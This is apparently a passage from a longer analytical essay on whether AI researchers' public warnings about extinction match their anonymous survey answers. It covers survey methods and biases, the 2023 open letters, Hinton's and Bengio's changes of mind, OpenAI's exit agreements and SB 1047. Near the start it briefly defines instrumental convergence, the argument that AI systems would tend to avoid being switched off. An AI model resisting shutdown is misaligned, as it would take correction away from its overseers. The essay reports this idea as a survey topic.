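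Knowing more about the arguments may also raise people's estimates. A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, the one in which respondents said ChatGPT had significantly affected how they saw AI progress, tested how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or people who are already worried may look for them. Still, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, far more than had heard of instrumental convergence.

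The relationship is weaker in the AI Impacts data. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to, or somewhat higher than, those of respondents who had thought about them less. Specialist knowledge alone therefore probably can't explain the difference between 5% and 25%. The summit's attendees had organised their careers around catastrophic risk, unlike a researcher who has only read a good deal about it.

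None of these surveys separates out employees of frontier labs, whose views matter most for judging what the labs announce. In the 2023 AI Impacts wave, researchers in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5%, but "industry" includes many companies that don't train the most capable models. A recent set of interviews about AI systems that improve themselves included researchers at frontier labs. But the interviewer chose participants for the diversity of their views, so the number who took each side wouldn't show how common those views are inside the companies.

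### The dispute over leading questions

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys argue that they invite alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. After reading the questions, Dietterich declined AI Impacts' invitation to take part in the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues have also criticised how AI Impacts frames its questions.

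In reply, AI Impacts points out that it asks about catastrophe in several ways and gets similar answers. Its staff also tested the questions on volunteers, who talked through their thinking as they answered. Half the respondents saw questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction.

These precautions answer part of the criticism by showing that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording. But every version mentions extinction, so comparing them can't show how mentioning it affects the answers. The UCL survey comes closer to isolating that effect because it has researchers choose their chief worry without asking them to imagine the end of humanity. Most researchers give extinction a real probability when AI Impacts asks about it directly, but few bring it up when the UCL team asks what worries them most. Both results help predict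 what researchers would say in public, because a journalist who asks "could AI kill everyone?" will hear more about extinction than one who asks "what worries you about AI?".

A related criticism is that people are bad at expressing small chances, and might write 5% when they mean something closer to one in a million. A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute gives this some support. They showed one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

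Grace doubts that the effect explains her results. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to write a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents wrote 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant something tiny. If careful thought about small probabilities lowered estimates, the people who had thought longest about AI should give the lowest ones, and they don't. The lightning example may also have lowered answers, just as Dietterich thinks the word "extinction" raises them. Even so, a change in format can move estimates so far that there is strong reason to compare answers over time only when the format has stayed the same.

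Grace also accepts that calling her result "a 5% risk of extinction" can mislead. The question also covers permanent disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. She thinks literal extinction may account for a small share of the 5%.

### Who answers, and who pays

Another objection is that worried people may be more likely to fill in a survey about AI's future. With a response rate of 15%, we can't tell from the replies alone how much this skews the results. Suppose 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If none of the non-respondents would have put it that high, the true share among all invited researchers would be 0.15 × 40% = 6%. If all of them would have, it would be 6% + 85% = 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but ruling them out requires further evidence.

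Most of AI Impacts' evidence concerns how people came to take part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Respondents received $50, which should have attracted some with no particular interest in the topic. Only 10.3% said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest". Those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median as everyone else, 5%.

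That last comparison is the most persuasive, because it removes the people most likely to have answered out of concern. It doesn't remove the opposite bias, from people who refused to answer because they find the subject silly or harmful, as Dietterich did. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that objections of this kind might account for about 10% of those who didn't reply, though she thinks that is probably too high. It is worth working out what would happen if it were right:

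1. About 20,000 researchers received the survey and 2,778 replied, which leaves about 17,200 who did not. Ten per cent of them is 1,720 objectors.

2. Suppose every objector would have put the risk at zero, and the other 18,280 researchers hold the same range of views as those who replied.

3. The middle of the whole group is the 10,000th answer, counting up from the lowest. The objectors take up the first 1,720 places, so the middle answer is number 8,280 among the remaining 18,280, which is about 45% of the way up.

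4. According to AI Impacts, the answer 45% of the way up is still 5%.

A boycott on that scale would therefore leave the median unchanged but lower the mean by about a twelfth. The median would fall only if the other non-respondents were less worried than the people who replied. AI Impacts looked up personal details of many non-respondents to see how they differed. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People whose first degree was from Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate makes the survey understate how worried the field is.

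Some critics suspect that the survey is biased toward its sponsors' views. Scientific American linked it to effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources to do the most good and has come to see AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the survey's money goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias, and it would be strange to spend so much on that to please a funder who wanted biased results.

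A sponsor can also influence respondents without meaning to. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about extinction for many years. Early response rates were about the same for all the logos, at 8% to 9%. She describes this as less than a careful experiment because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. The comparison also shows only whether people replied, and a researcher who recognises a sponsor known for its warnings might reply just as readily but give a higher estimate of the risk.

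AI Impacts has its own complaints about the UCL survey. Only 4% of the people invited replied, the authors weren't transparent about how they chose whom to invite, and they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. They also don't appear to report any attempt to measure how non-respondents differed. The UCL sample is about 50% larger than the AI Impacts one, but a larger sample reduces only random error, which was already small in both. AI Impacts has better evidence about who answered. The UCL survey is still valuable because it measures worry in general, which AI Impacts' probability questions don't.

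### Faster or slower

Researchers' views on the pace of AI development are easier to compare with public statements than their probability estimates are, because people often argue for going faster or slower in open letters and company documents. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster. Researchers who gave a median risk of 5% were thus split almost evenly between slower and faster.

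When the UCL team asked whether people should develop AI as fast as possible, four in ten researchers disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Someone who is happy with the current speed could also disagree, so the result isn't clear evidence of a move towards caution since 2023. Researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable tended to favour speed and to see more benefits than risks.

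*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The 2023 figure was about a third, but it came from a different question. "Frontier AI" covers only the most advanced systems, and a researcher could want to slow those while speeding up AI for medicine. The result also depends on who took part, and on whether the question was about a slowdown by one country or by all of them. AI Impacts' question told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally, which removes the fear of falling behind a rival. Until somebody repeats that question, the November figure suggests that opinion may have moved but doesn't reliably show how far.

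### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Suppose that 40% of the researchers in a department put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, but each of them believes that only 5% of their colleagues do. Most will probably keep quiet, which will make the belief look even rarer. If several then sign a public letter, others may learn that their view is common and speak up too, even though nobody's estimate of the risk has changed. Measuring this misperception, called pluralistic ignorance, among AI researchers would therefore help explain sudden waves of public warnings.

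The 2022 survey of language-technology researchers by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues is the best evidence that researchers misjudge each other's views. About 480 people gave their own opinions, and on many questions they also predicted how the others would answer. They overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling up existing methods and in the usefulness of benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. They underestimated how many valued insights from linguistics and other disciplines. One explanation is that they judged the whole field by its most visible successes and most confident members.

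In the same survey, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They answered a few months before ChatGPT came out, when few of them had any public reason to think much about the question. More people in the field took such dangers seriously than some had assumed.

Grace wrote that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and she offered her survey as proof that some do. But if a few loud voices dominate the public debate, as O'Donovan and colleagues argue, researchers might now overestimate how common the worry is. Both could be right about different audiences. A researcher who works mainly with sceptics may think her worry is rare, while someone who learns about the field from newspapers may think everybody shares it. A future survey could test this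 by asking respondents what share of their colleagues would put the risk at 10% or more, then comparing those guesses with the respondents' own estimates of the risk.

There is less evidence on whether anonymity changes what AI researchers say. In 2021, about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI received a two-question survey, and 44 replied. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that too little technical research on AI safety would make the future drastically worse than it could have been, and a 30% chance that AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended would do so.

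A reader who compared these answers with lower estimates from elsewhere suggested that several small effects might together explain the difference. Chance could be one, people may tend to give lower estimates publicly under their own names, and respondents knew who was running the survey and may have adjusted their answers to suit. The second effect would mean that these specialists sound calmer in public than they are, and the third that they sounded more worried in the survey than they are. The survey's 44 answers aren't enough to tell these two effects apart.

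A better test would promise full anonymity to only a random half of the researchers, as Braghieri's experiment did. The AI surveys didn't do this. AI Impacts also writes to each researcher individually, so a nervous employee might wonder how private the answers are, even though readers can't trace them.

### Where a trend line is possible

Only AI Impacts has published answers to the same questions from similar groups over several years. Eligibility changed in 2023, when AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six, but it found that the wider group gave similar answers about existential risk. Across the three waves, the median risk estimate stayed at about 5% from 2016 to 2023, while researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner and gave more support to safety research.

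Extending that line to the 25% from the 2026 summit would be a mistake. One reader of the summit results made a similar comparison, suggesting that uncertainty about when advanced AI would arrive had fallen about tenfold since the 2023 survey. Another replied that the two surveys had mostly covered different people. Specialists who meet at a summit may agree with each other more than several thousand authors do, and they may have agreed just as much in 2023.

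The Harvard event's result is similarly hard to compare with the AI Impacts surveys. Its audience gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began, compared with the researchers' 16.2% in 2023. But the audience was self-selected, and the organisers had adapted the AI Impacts question, adding the word "unimpeded" and offering ranges in place of an open box. They also asked it more than two years later. The organisers themselves list these differences as reasons for the gap, and nobody can tell how much of it is due to the passage of time.

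The AI Impacts surveys allow one comparison of anonymous and public views. Researchers answered the 2022 survey that summer, before ChatGPT, and the next one in October 2023, so the public letters of spring 2023 fall between the two. Public warnings of extinction became much more common over that period, but the median anonymous estimate of the risk didn't change. In the earlier arithmetic, the change in P was large and the change in A looks small, so D is positive. Some of the new urgency may still have come from evidence, since a median can miss changes in individual answers and researchers in 2023 expected advanced AI 13 years sooner than those surveyed in 2022. The rest would have to come from people becoming more willing to speak, or from different people being heard.

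No such pair of surveys exists for the political turn of early 2025. The UCL team published its paper in March 2026, but researchers filled in the questionnaire in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The summit and the November 2026 survey came after the turn, but neither repeated an earlier question with the same kind of people. AI Impacts' unpublished 2024 wave could supply the "before" measurement. For the "after" measurement, Grace's team or someone else would have to ask authors from the same six venues the same questions again.

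## Spring 2023: public warnings multiply

Two open letters and one resignation put the risk of human extinction from AI on front pages between March and May 2023. AI Impacts ran anonymous surveys of AI researchers before these events, in summer 2022, and after them, in October 2023. Comparing the two sets of answers helps show whether researchers had become more worried or only more willing to say so.

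### Two letters and a resignation

The Future of Life Institute published the first letter on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They included Elon Musk, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company did not sign, Communications of the ACM noted, but The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers on the list. Some signatures were fake, including LeCun's and that of China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

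People refused to sign the pause letter for opposite reasons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later said that a six-month pause would achieve nothing unless the whole world, including China, joined in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, thought the proposed pause was far too little and wanted governments to ban frontier development. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence that someone wasn't worried about AI risk.

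Signatures are hard to interpret too. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 people, nearly all early signers, and 37 replied. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer hadn't read the whole letter. Some wanted to alert regulators or the public, while others hoped to give companies an excuse to slow down. In their summary for Communications of the ACM, the students add that many signers were not mainly worried about existential risk.

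These signers agreed with the letter's general direction and, apparently without being pressured, accepted somebody else's wording, which was more alarming than their own views. Counting each signature as a warning of extinction would therefore overstate how many experts were giving one.

Hinton didn't sign the pause letter because he worked at Google and didn't want to criticise it or other companies publicly until he had left. At the start of May he announced that he had resigned to speak freely about AI's dangers. He later clarified that Google had acted responsibly, and that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering how his words would affect the company. His job could have kept him from speaking freely even if nobody at Google told him to keep quiet.

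The second letter was the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of 30 May. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed when it came out. The statement was 22 words long and proposed no pause or law. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The short text let people who disagreed about the pause sign the same warning.

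### What the surveys recorded

The table takes its comparisons of the two surveys from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and one 2022 median from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

| Anonymous answers | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar: median | 5% | 5% |
| – mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
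| Chance that losing control of AI causes it: median | 10% | 10% |
| – mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Chance that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad": median | 5% | 5% |
| – mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share who put "extremely bad" at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task | 2060 | 2047 |

None of the risk estimates rose noticeably. If a substantial minority had become much more worried, the means should have risen even with the medians unchanged, but one mean rose by half a point and the other two fell. Only 149 people answered the first question in 2022, so given random error, the true change could be anywhere from a 3-point fall to a 4-point rise. This range rules out a large increase in the typical respondent's worry, but not a modest one.

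Between 2016 and 2022, the year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of beating humans at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next fourteen months, it moved thirteen years earlier. The question's format cannot explain a shift this large. In 2023, half the respondents got a version that tends to produce later dates, and even they expected a 50% chance within 34 years, compared with 37 years for all respondents in 2022.

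Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers expected 21 sooner and 11 later than before, and the average date came forward by only one year. ChatGPT may have persuaded researchers that one system could do many different things, which would matter more for the general question than for any single task. A year of excitement about AI may also have affected the vaguest and most distant forecasts most.

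The simplest reading is that researchers changed their minds about when advanced AI would arrive, while warnings about extinction increased mostly because people became more willing to speak. But expecting advanced AI sooner can itself be a reason to speak. The two risk questions asked in both surveys that mention extinction directly have no deadline, so someone who came to expect the same danger sooner would give the same answer.

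Expecting AI sooner can raise estimates of its risk within a fixed period, even if views of how dangerous it is don't change. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines that beat humans at every task by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, which implies about 33% by 2047 if we draw a straight line between those points. A year later the forecast for 2047 was 50%. If such machines have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from those that arrive by 2047 rises by roughly half, from 0.33 × 5% = 1.7% to 0.5 × 5% = 2.5%. AI Impacts didn't ask about extinction within a fixed period until 2023, so the surveys can't show whether researchers' own estimates rose in this way.

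### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton's and Bengio's accounts at the time fit this pattern. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) quotes an interview in which Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. He had previously thought such systems were 30 to 50 years away or more. His evidence was technical. GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain but held "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that it might have a better way of learning.

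In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes a slower change of mind. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI and understood the argument, but he thought the danger was far off. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had expected to take longest. He shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

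Bengio also grew more afraid that humans would lose control of AI. He began reading about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had known the basic argument for years, but it became urgent to him once he expected human-level AI to arrive sooner.

These accounts aren't conclusive, because people tend to describe their own changes of mind flatteringly. Still, Hinton and Bengio both name particular systems and say what surprised them, and someone who only wanted attention would have had little reason to admit to decades of misjudgement. Bengio writes that it was painful to face the idea that his life's work might be destructive. The evidence had begun to change Hinton's mind in 2022, while he was still at Google, and leaving the company changed what he felt free to say. Judging by his signatures alone would therefore date his worry too late, to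 May 2023.

Press reports can also distort the record. Taylor reported that Bengio had said he felt "lost" (*Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023). A BBC headline had attributed the word to him, but Bengio says he never used it to the BBC or anyone else.

The flat survey results don't contradict either man, because so few people signed the extinction statement. Suppose all 350 original signers were among the roughly 20,000 authors AI Impacts contacted, and each had raised their estimate from 5% to 50%. The group's average would have risen by 350 ÷ 20,000 × 45 = 0.8 points, too little for the survey to detect. Bengio and Hendrycks, who both signed, are among the respondents whom Grace and colleagues thank by name. But nobody can link the thanked names to answers, so the surveys can show only that the field as a whole had not become much more worried, not whether the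 signers had changed their minds.

### Researchers who were already worried

The organisers of the extinction statement thought many experts had been worried all along. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that such concerns can be difficult to voice, and that the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them.

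Hendrycks was promoting his own campaign, but the 2022 survey supports him. That summer, 559 researchers estimated the chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, and 48% of them, or about 268, put it at 10% or more. That is three-quarters of the number who signed the extinction statement at its launch. AI Impacts had invited only half of one year's authors at two conferences, and about one in six replied, so the field probably contained many times more, enough for the organisers to have filled their list with researchers who were worried before ChatGPT existed.

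A small change can lead such people to speak publicly. Suppose ten researchers all think the danger deserves a public warning. The first will sign a letter whatever the others do, the second will sign once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten sign. Now suppose the first researcher gets a job at a frontier lab and decides to wait for one other signature. Then nobody signs, even though their beliefs about the danger haven't changed.

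This kind of chain, in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next, is called a cascade. The extinction statement seems to have spread this way. According to Roose, the organisers first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the major labs, where some employees signed. The organisers also collected the names before publication, so nobody had to be the first to sign in public. Lichtenberg notes that, in Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of cascades, a true warning can spread this way as readily as a false one.

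It is hard to say how much of the public alarm came from evidence, because ChatGPT both surprised Bengio and made journalists and politicians eager to hear from AI researchers. In May, President Biden met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and Altman asked the Senate for regulation. By June, a warning would not have sounded eccentric even to business leaders. Taylor reports that 42% of 119 chief executives surveyed at a Yale meeting, from companies such as Walmart and Coca-Cola, thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years.

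Anonymous respondents read the same news, so the new attention could have influenced their answers too. Because the headlines were about extinction, any such influence should have raised their estimates of its likelihood, but those estimates were unchanged after six months. In October 2023, 55% of the respondents asked thought people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently thought extinction was a real possibility and still found the public discussion of it confused.

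### The charge of hype

Some of the strongest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In its summary of their response, DAIR, a research institute that Gebru founded, says AI's harms are already "real and present" and calls for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

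Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk had started his own AI company, xAI, by July 2023. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have given a newcomer time to catch up.

LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought this was many years away. He argued that engineers in 1930 could not have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one yet, but turbojets still became very reliable. If an AI system turned out to be unsafe, he said, people would simply not build it. Bengio fears that companies are racing to build such systems before anyone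 knows how to control them, and so might not stop in time.

LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest in the argument, since it was developing AI and he opposed rules that would keep research "under lock and key". But he already held his view before the debate over the pause. In a conversation about the pause, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said LeCun had been speaking up against AI hype for a long time (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). Such consistency is good evidence of sincerity, whichever side the speaker is on.

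If the warnings were marketing, the people who sell AI should have given them most readily when doing so least constrained their business. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei fit this pattern, since all three declined to sign a letter calling for a six-month halt to their most advanced work but signed a one-sentence warning that committed them to nothing. However, Hassabis's objection that a pause would fail without China also explains his choice, so we can't infer his motives from what he signed.

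Marketing explains Hinton's and Bengio's warnings much less well. Hinton's was the kind of statement that can lose the speaker money, a job or standing, although at 75 he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. Bengio was a university professor and was not selling a chatbot.

Private messages that the lab leaders wrote before ChatGPT would be better evidence, because they had no public to impress then. If they expressed the same fears in those messages, they probably didn't invent them for publicity. It would also help to know whether they delayed profitable products because of those fears, or supported rules that would restrict their own companies more than their rivals. Hendrycks's remark that industry leaders had worried in private suggests they were sincere, but it is second-hand.

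Even a sincere warning could distract people from present harms. An essay in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination among the problems that it says deserve the attention given to extinction. Individual researchers seem able to worry about both. In the October 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same about worsening economic inequality. But newspapers have limited space, and legislatures have limited time. Testing whether the warnings distracted people would require comparing how much coverage, funding and lawmaking went to problems like wrongful arrests before and after spring 2023.

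## 2024: what lab employees were free to say

Geoffrey Hinton could speak freely about AI's dangers once he had left Google. People who left OpenAI around the same time risked a large part of their wealth if they did so, because of the paperwork the company gave departing staff. Politics had little to do with this, since President Biden's order on AI safety was in force throughout 2024 and senators were inviting former lab employees to testify about the dangers.

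### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earn gradually. Employees would normally expect to keep the equity they have already earned, called "vested" equity, when they leave. Companies often offer departing staff extra severance pay in return for a promise not to criticise them. OpenAI instead threatened to take back vested equity from those who refused to make that promise.

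Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms in two reports in May 2024. They worked as follows:

1. A departing employee had 60 days to sign a "general release", a document that gives up legal claims against the company. Anyone who didn't sign could lose their vested equity.

2. The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, and a promise not to reveal that the first promise existed.

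3. OpenAI sometimes gave people only seven days to sign, though it extended the deadline when they objected.

4. When employees resisted the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI warned that it could exclude them from tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff can turn their equity into cash. OpenAI was a private company, so they had few other ways to sell.

The secrecy made it easy to misread people's silence. Suppose ten people leave a lab, four of them are seriously worried about safety, and three of those four would speak out if they could. Without an agreement, seven stay silent, and one of the seven (14%) is worried. If all ten have signed the agreement, nobody speaks, and 40% of the silent people are worried. An outsider who didn't know about the agreement would estimate 14% instead of 40%.

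The terms came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, refused to sign. Apparently everyone before him had signed. He estimated that the equity at stake was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, although he wasn't sure yet what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

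OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, Futurism reported. That may be true, but OpenAI would not have needed to cancel any equity if the threat alone made everyone comply. Sam Altman apologised for the clause and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". But according to Gizmodo, documents leaked to Vox showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman also said his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, but Piper found the old terms in a document dated 29 April.

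On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. According to Quartz, it also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from it, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes those released as "a majority". Senior people seem the most likely to have negotiated a mutual clause, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most.

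Some former employees have since criticised the company in ways that the old agreement would presumably have ruled out. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve of them asked to take part in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and accused the company of betraying its original mission. But OpenAI's message of May 2024 did not give up control of tender offers, and former staff can remain dependent on the company's goodwill for years. Ho, a researcher who had left to start a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about" his locked-up OpenAI equity, a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He didn't say that it kept him quiet, but someone in that position has a financial reason not to antagonise the company.

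### The Right to Warn letter

Twelve days after OpenAI's message, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calling on AI companies to commit to four principles. Companies would not ban criticism about risk or punish it by interfering with vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would let staff voice concerns openly as long as trade secrets were protected. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

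The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts. Many of the dangers that worried the signers were not yet regulated. An engineer who warned that her employer was about to release a dangerous model might not have been protected, because the release might have been legal.

The list of signers in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* breaks down like this:

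| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

Four of the five current employees withheld their names, compared with two of the eight former ones. We would expect this if people feared their employer, and the signers wrote that some of them feared retaliation. The political climate probably doesn't explain the difference, since both groups faced the same one.

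But thirteen people are a tiny sample, and a letter about retaliation will attract those who are most afraid of it. Some may have withheld their names for milder reasons, such as wanting to avoid reporters. The anonymous signers endorsed the same words as the named ones, so their signatures don't show that they were more alarmed in private than in public.

The share of anonymous signers also does not rise steadily with fear. If 100 employees agree with a letter, and 50 sign by name, 30 sign anonymously and 20 do not sign, then 30 of the 80 signatures (38%) are anonymous. If the company then starts hunting for leakers and 25 of the anonymous signers drop out, the share falls to 5 of 55 (9%). Someone who looked only at the list would think that employees had become less afraid.

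Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the letter came with few specific allegations. Confidentiality agreements may have kept the signers from saying more, or they may have had little to reveal. That August, two of the signers gave more detail in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. These allegations are about OpenAI's conduct and provide little evidence of how dangerous its models were. Saunders and Kokotajlo also wrote that truly dangerous systems did not exist yet.

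### Companies and staff on the same bill

Saunders and Kokotajlo were writing about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm, and would have protected employees who reported dangers to the state. Between 21 August and 9 September 2024, two frontier labs and a group of current and former lab employees took public positions on the bill. The political climate and the evidence about AI barely changed in those three weeks, so neither can explain why the positions differed.

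OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should handle threats such as biological weapons, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. He did not deny the dangers. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

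On the same day, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people might seriously misuse AI in as little as one to three years. The word "catastrophic" appears nine times in Amodei's letter and never in Kwon's.

Both companies trained the same kind of model and would have faced the same rules, so a shared commercial interest can't explain why they differed. Their leaders may have held different beliefs about the danger, expected different costs, or wanted to please different customers and recruits. Anthropic also shifted towards the bill after legislators adopted many of the amendments it had proposed, including one that sharply limited the state's power to act before any harm had occurred.

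Saunders and Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of bad faith, because Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it. Kwon's letter did endorse three federal bills, which he said would support a government safety institute, widen access to AI research tools and fund education. Those bills would have constrained OpenAI much less than SB 1047, so endorsing them is only weak evidence that the company wanted binding rules.

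On 9 September the employees published their own statement in favour of SB 1047. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", and that companies could feasibly test for them. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports around 120 signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113, about a third of whom (37) worked for companies that opposed the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind.

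Kokotajlo and Saunders signed both this statement and the Right to Warn letter. The June letter mentioned human extinction, but the examples in the September statement to the governor were biological weapons and cyberattacks. The change looks like a response to the audience, although the wording may simply have followed the harms that the bill covered.

In its letter, Anthropic also called the bill's whistleblower protections "overly expansive" and open to abuse. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, nevertheless signed the employees' statement. The company and Olah both favoured the bill on balance, so they may have disagreed only about these protections, which would have given staff more power to report on their employer.

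The signers chose to sign, so they are not a random sample of lab staff. Many had already left the labs, often because they were worried. Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that he resigned from OpenAI because he had "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions by themselves. Nobody asked employees who opposed the bill to sign a rival statement. As an illustration, if the labs had 6,000 employees and only 10% of them supported SB 1047, that would still be 600 people, enough to fill the list five times.

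The comparison rules out the political climate and the evidence as explanations, but not the selection of speakers, since executives and engineers are different people who may honestly disagree. To show that a job changes what someone says, we would need to compare what the same person says with and without it. Hinton's resignation and the OpenAI exit agreements come closer to allowing that.

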